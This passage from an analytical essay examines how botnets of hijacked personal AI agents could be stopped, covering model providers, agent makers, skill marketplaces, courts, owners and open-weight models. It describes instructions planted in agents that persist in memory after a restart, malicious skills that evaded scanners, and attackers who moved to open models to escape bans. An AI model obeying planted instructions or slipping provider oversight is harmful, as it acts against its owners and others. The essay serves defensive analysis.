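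Supporters can reply that a credential need not reveal the owner's name. The agent could use a different identifier on each website and prove only that some issuer can reach its owner. The issuer could keep the owner's identity secret unless a court ordered it to disclose it. Websites could ask for credentials only before risky actions, such as payments or opening accounts, so that ordinary reading stayed anonymous.

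This reply deals with most of the tracking between websites, but somebody would still hold the list of owners, and people in countries with weak courts would have little reason to trust a promise about court orders. For hijacked agents, a limited scheme seems better than a universal one, since most of the benefit comes from warning owners and stopping suspicious payments, and neither requires every website to know whose agent is visiting. Even a limited scheme would have to accommodate people who run open-source agents at home, who may have no company to vouch for them.

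## Who could shut such a botnet down

Defenders can stop a hijacked agent without knowing who hijacked it. If the agent depends on a model provider, as most probably do, the provider can cut it off at once. The makers of hijacked routers never had this power. Lee's claim that an AI botnet comes with a leash is therefore largely right about hijacked agents. But a provider first has to notice the hijacking, and it can do nothing about an agent whose model runs in the owner's home. Nobody has yet had to shut down a botnet of this kind, so the evidence comes from related cases.

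### Model providers

A provider receives the text of every request, including any planted instructions the agent has just read. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company finds suspicious activity through detection tools, its enforcement team, outside partners and public information. Investigators then review what the user was doing, and Anthropic bans the accounts involved. The law firm Mishcon de Reya noted that Anthropic keeps queries to its Fable model for 30 days to check for misuse, and passes cybersecurity queries to a less capable model.

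Anthropic can ban accounts and has done so many times. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how spies used Claude Code against about 30 organisations until the company stopped them. Anthropic later studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026. In June it banned an account whose user was building a commercial surveillance platform, before the platform was in operation, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026).

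Stolen keys are a closer parallel to hijacking, because the attacker's requests come through an innocent customer's account. In spring 2026, a politically motivated hacker spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys, and mixed his or her requests with those of the keys' owners. Anthropic disrupted the campaign, but the hacker had already broken into at least 14 of the 42 target organisations.

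Taking a month to shut down a botnet would be far too slow if its operator keeps each agent for a week. A large botnet should be easier to spot than a single hacker, since the same instructions might appear in thousands of accounts. A botnet of a few hundred agents that each send an occasional email could last much longer.

Suspending an account also does not remove malware from the owner's computer. Anthropic described how password-stealing software stayed on victims' computers after account resets and sent the new logins to the criminals. Planted instructions can similarly survive in an agent's memory, so a hijacking might resume when the provider restores the account.

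### What a suspension costs the owner

Banning a spy cuts off the person who misused the service, but suspending Ines and Paul's hijacked account would deprive the couple of the assistant that pays their bills, although they had done nothing wrong. The provider will also sometimes suspend an account that it wrongly believes was hijacked.

Suppose a provider has a million customers with personal agents, and attackers have hijacked 1,000 of those agents. The provider writes a rule that catches 95% of the hijacked agents and wrongly flags one in 200 of the others. The rule would suspend 950 customers with hijacked agents and about 5,000 whose agents were working normally. Requiring stronger evidence before suspending anyone would reduce the number of wrongful suspensions, but the provider would miss more of the hijacked agents.

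Providers already close accounts on a much larger scale. Anthropic banned 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, according to 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. Users filed 398,000 appeals, of which 42,000 succeeded, or about 230 a day. Fewer than 4% of the bans led to an appeal, which suggests that most of the accounts were disposable, though the article treats appeals as close to useless. The figures cover every kind of violation and don't show how many accounts had been hijacked.

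The couple might find it harder than most people to win an appeal, because the provider's records would show their agent doing what the provider had accused it of. They would have to show that someone else gave the orders.

One rule can affect many owners of personal agents at once. In February 2026, Google restricted people who had connected OpenClaw to Antigravity, its coding platform, because their heavy use was slowing the service for others. VentureBeat reported that some users said they had lost access to their Google accounts. On 27 February, Google restored access for everyone it had restricted for using outside tools, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). It kept the rule but promised clear steps for restoring accounts in future. Google reversed the restrictions within days, but losing email for even that long can be harmful.

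A provider could ask suspended customers to prove who they are before it lets them back, but this creates another way to lose an account. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported on people who said Anthropic had blocked them after they verified their identity with Russian documents.

Gentler measures seem better suited to hijacking. The provider could refuse the suspicious request and keep answering the rest, or stop the agent from using its tools until Paul confirmed what he wanted. It would also need to choose carefully how to warn him, because the couple's agent sorts their mail and would probably read an emailed warning before they did.

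### Agent makers

OpenClaw runs on its owners' machines and sends their requests directly to a provider, so its developers normally wouldn't notice a hijacking. They can make new installations safer, but they have no way to turn off existing ones.

*From Clawdbot to OpenClaw* (Cardiet, 2026) describes a protection that OpenClaw has had from early on. The installer warns that the agent can run commands and open files, and it stops unless the owner agrees to continue. Owners see this warning only once, possibly months before anything goes wrong. A prompt before each risky action would limit a hijacked agent more, but by default OpenClaw doesn't ask before running commands. Owners who see dozens of prompts a day may also stop reading them.

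Updates protect only the owners who install them, and most exposed instances were still running old versions in February. Automatic updates would reach more owners, but they would also give enormous power to anyone who got hold of the key for publishing them, as the attacker in the Cline case did.

### Skill marketplaces

A marketplace's operators can see every skill published there and can refuse to distribute any of them. *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* (Underhill, 2026) reported in February that ClawHub had started using VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, after hundreds of malicious skills circulated undetected.

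According to OpenClaw, ClawHub computes a fingerprint of each new skill and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If the database has no verdict yet, ClawHub uploads the whole skill, and a tool based on Google's Gemini model examines what the code does. The tool looks for warning signs such as downloads of other programs, access to sensitive data, and text that could push an agent into unsafe behaviour. ClawHub approves harmless skills, puts warnings on suspicious ones, and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans every active skill daily in case a harmless one has changed.

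OpenClaw called scanning skills for viruses "not a silver bullet", because a skill can misdirect an agent in ordinary language that a virus scanner wouldn't recognise as a threat. This gap is serious because a botnet operator who wants to keep agents working through the agents' own models needs instructions more than malware.

Some malicious skills have got through anyway. Unit 42 found one on ClawHub that evaded both of the marketplace's scanners, and two others that manipulated agents to make money for the skills' creators. OpenClaw has since begun running an NVIDIA analysis tool on all skills as well.

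Blocking downloads of a skill protects owners who have not yet installed it but does not remove it from agents that already have it. OpenClaw's announcement mentions no way to recall installed copies.

### Courts and internet companies

Courts and police have fought botnets the longest, usually by seizing the servers and domains used to run them, as American investigators did with Kimwolf and Popa in 2026. These seizures can stop a botnet quickly, but they don't repair the hijacked devices, so other botnets can take them over.

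If hijacked agents take orders from one web page, the company hosting the page can delete it, often without waiting for a court. But seizing a server might achieve less against these agents than against an ordinary botnet, because an agent that has saved its orders in memory could keep following them without a server.

Police have sometimes gone further and cleaned the victims' machines. In January 2021, police in several countries took over the servers of Emotet, a botnet of infected Windows computers. That April, they used the servers to send out a file that removed the malware, though Emotet was spreading again by November. With hijacked agents, a court could in principle let investigators replace the planted text with an instruction for each agent to warn its owner. Police would then be instructing assistants that can read people's private correspondence, which is a much greater intrusion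 than deleting a file. No court is known to have approved anything like it.

Hosting companies may be better placed to help. Most exposed OpenClaw instances run on rented servers, many of them from Tencent, Alibaba or Baidu. These companies could warn their customers or block access to the exposed control pages. They couldn't help Ines and Paul, who use a computer in their own home.

### Owners

An owner can stop any hijacked agent by turning off the computer it runs on, wherever its model runs. But Cardiet warned that an attacker who has changed an agent's memory or settings may have left instructions that survive a restart. In that case, the owner has to reinstall the agent and replace every password and key it could reach.

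To prevent this, Cardiet advises owners to keep the control page off the internet, give the agent its own accounts with few rights, and make it ask before it runs commands, changes files or uses the browser. The advice is sensible but demanding. Many OpenClaw owners probably can't follow it, and some installed the agent so that they wouldn't have to think about such things. OpenClaw's creator had described it as an unfinished hobby project that most non-technical people shouldn't use.

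### When there is no provider

The main weakness in Lee's claim is that people can run open-weight models without a provider. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't monitor the people who use them, ban anyone or withdraw the model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, one of the leading open-weight models, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in tests by the safety non-profit SaferAI.

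Anthropic has seen some attackers move to open models to escape its safeguards and bans. Axios reported that a consultant for Mali's security authorities had used Claude to build a system that compiled dossiers on people from mobile phone data. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the government then ran the system locally on other models.

These people were choosing a model for their own system, whereas an operator who has hijacked Ines and Paul's agent is using the model the couple chose and pay for. To escape the provider, the operator would have to find hardware for an open-weight model, and could then run an agent on it directly instead of hijacking one. Pressure from providers is therefore likely to drive attackers away from hijacked agents as a source of computing, even if it does little to reduce the number of attacks.

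Those who switch to open-weight models give up some ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written by Barry for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, estimated that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was about as good at cybersecurity as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute had found a similar gap in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

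| Source | Open-weight model | What the test measured | Result against closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months behind |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months behind |
| Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), August | GLM-5.3 | Finding known flaws in software | Ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
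| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | An index of cybersecurity ability | 6 to 7 months behind |

The August result shows that the gap depends on the test. AISI also considered its long attacks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it had fewer of them, and nobody was defending the simulated networks. But three of the four results agree well enough to suggest a gap of roughly half a year. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so it has probably narrowed.

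The half-year gap gives defenders some time to fix the flaws that the newest closed models can find, but open models can still do harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October study in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. The gap hardly matters to an operator who wants to send believable emails to Ines's friends, because that takes no special hacking skill.

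The cost of computing, the other limit Lee describes, may be even weaker. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long test runs cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro made the least progress of the four, but an attacker could afford many more attempts with it.

Z.ai tried to keep some control over GLM-5.3 by first giving it only to selected security partners. This can give defenders more time, but it stops working once anyone can download the model.

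### How many personal agents have no provider

Nobody has published a count of how many personal agents run on a model hosted in the owner's home. The number of open-weight model users would be a poor substitute, because many of them access the models through a company. An OpenClaw owner who pays DeepSeek for access is using an open-weight model, but DeepSeek can still close the account.

Probably only a small share of agents run without an outside model provider today. Most of the agents found in scans are on rented servers. These are often cheap machines without the graphics processors that a capable model needs, so their agents must usually call a model hosted elsewhere. Most household computers can't run a large model well either. People who care a lot about privacy or dislike monthly fees are the most likely to run their own model.

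That could change fairly quickly. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models within a year. The finding concerned general ability, and many families still don't own such a card. But if the pattern holds, a household agent in late 2027 could run at home on a model about as capable as today's best. If someone hijacked that agent, only its owner could turn it off.
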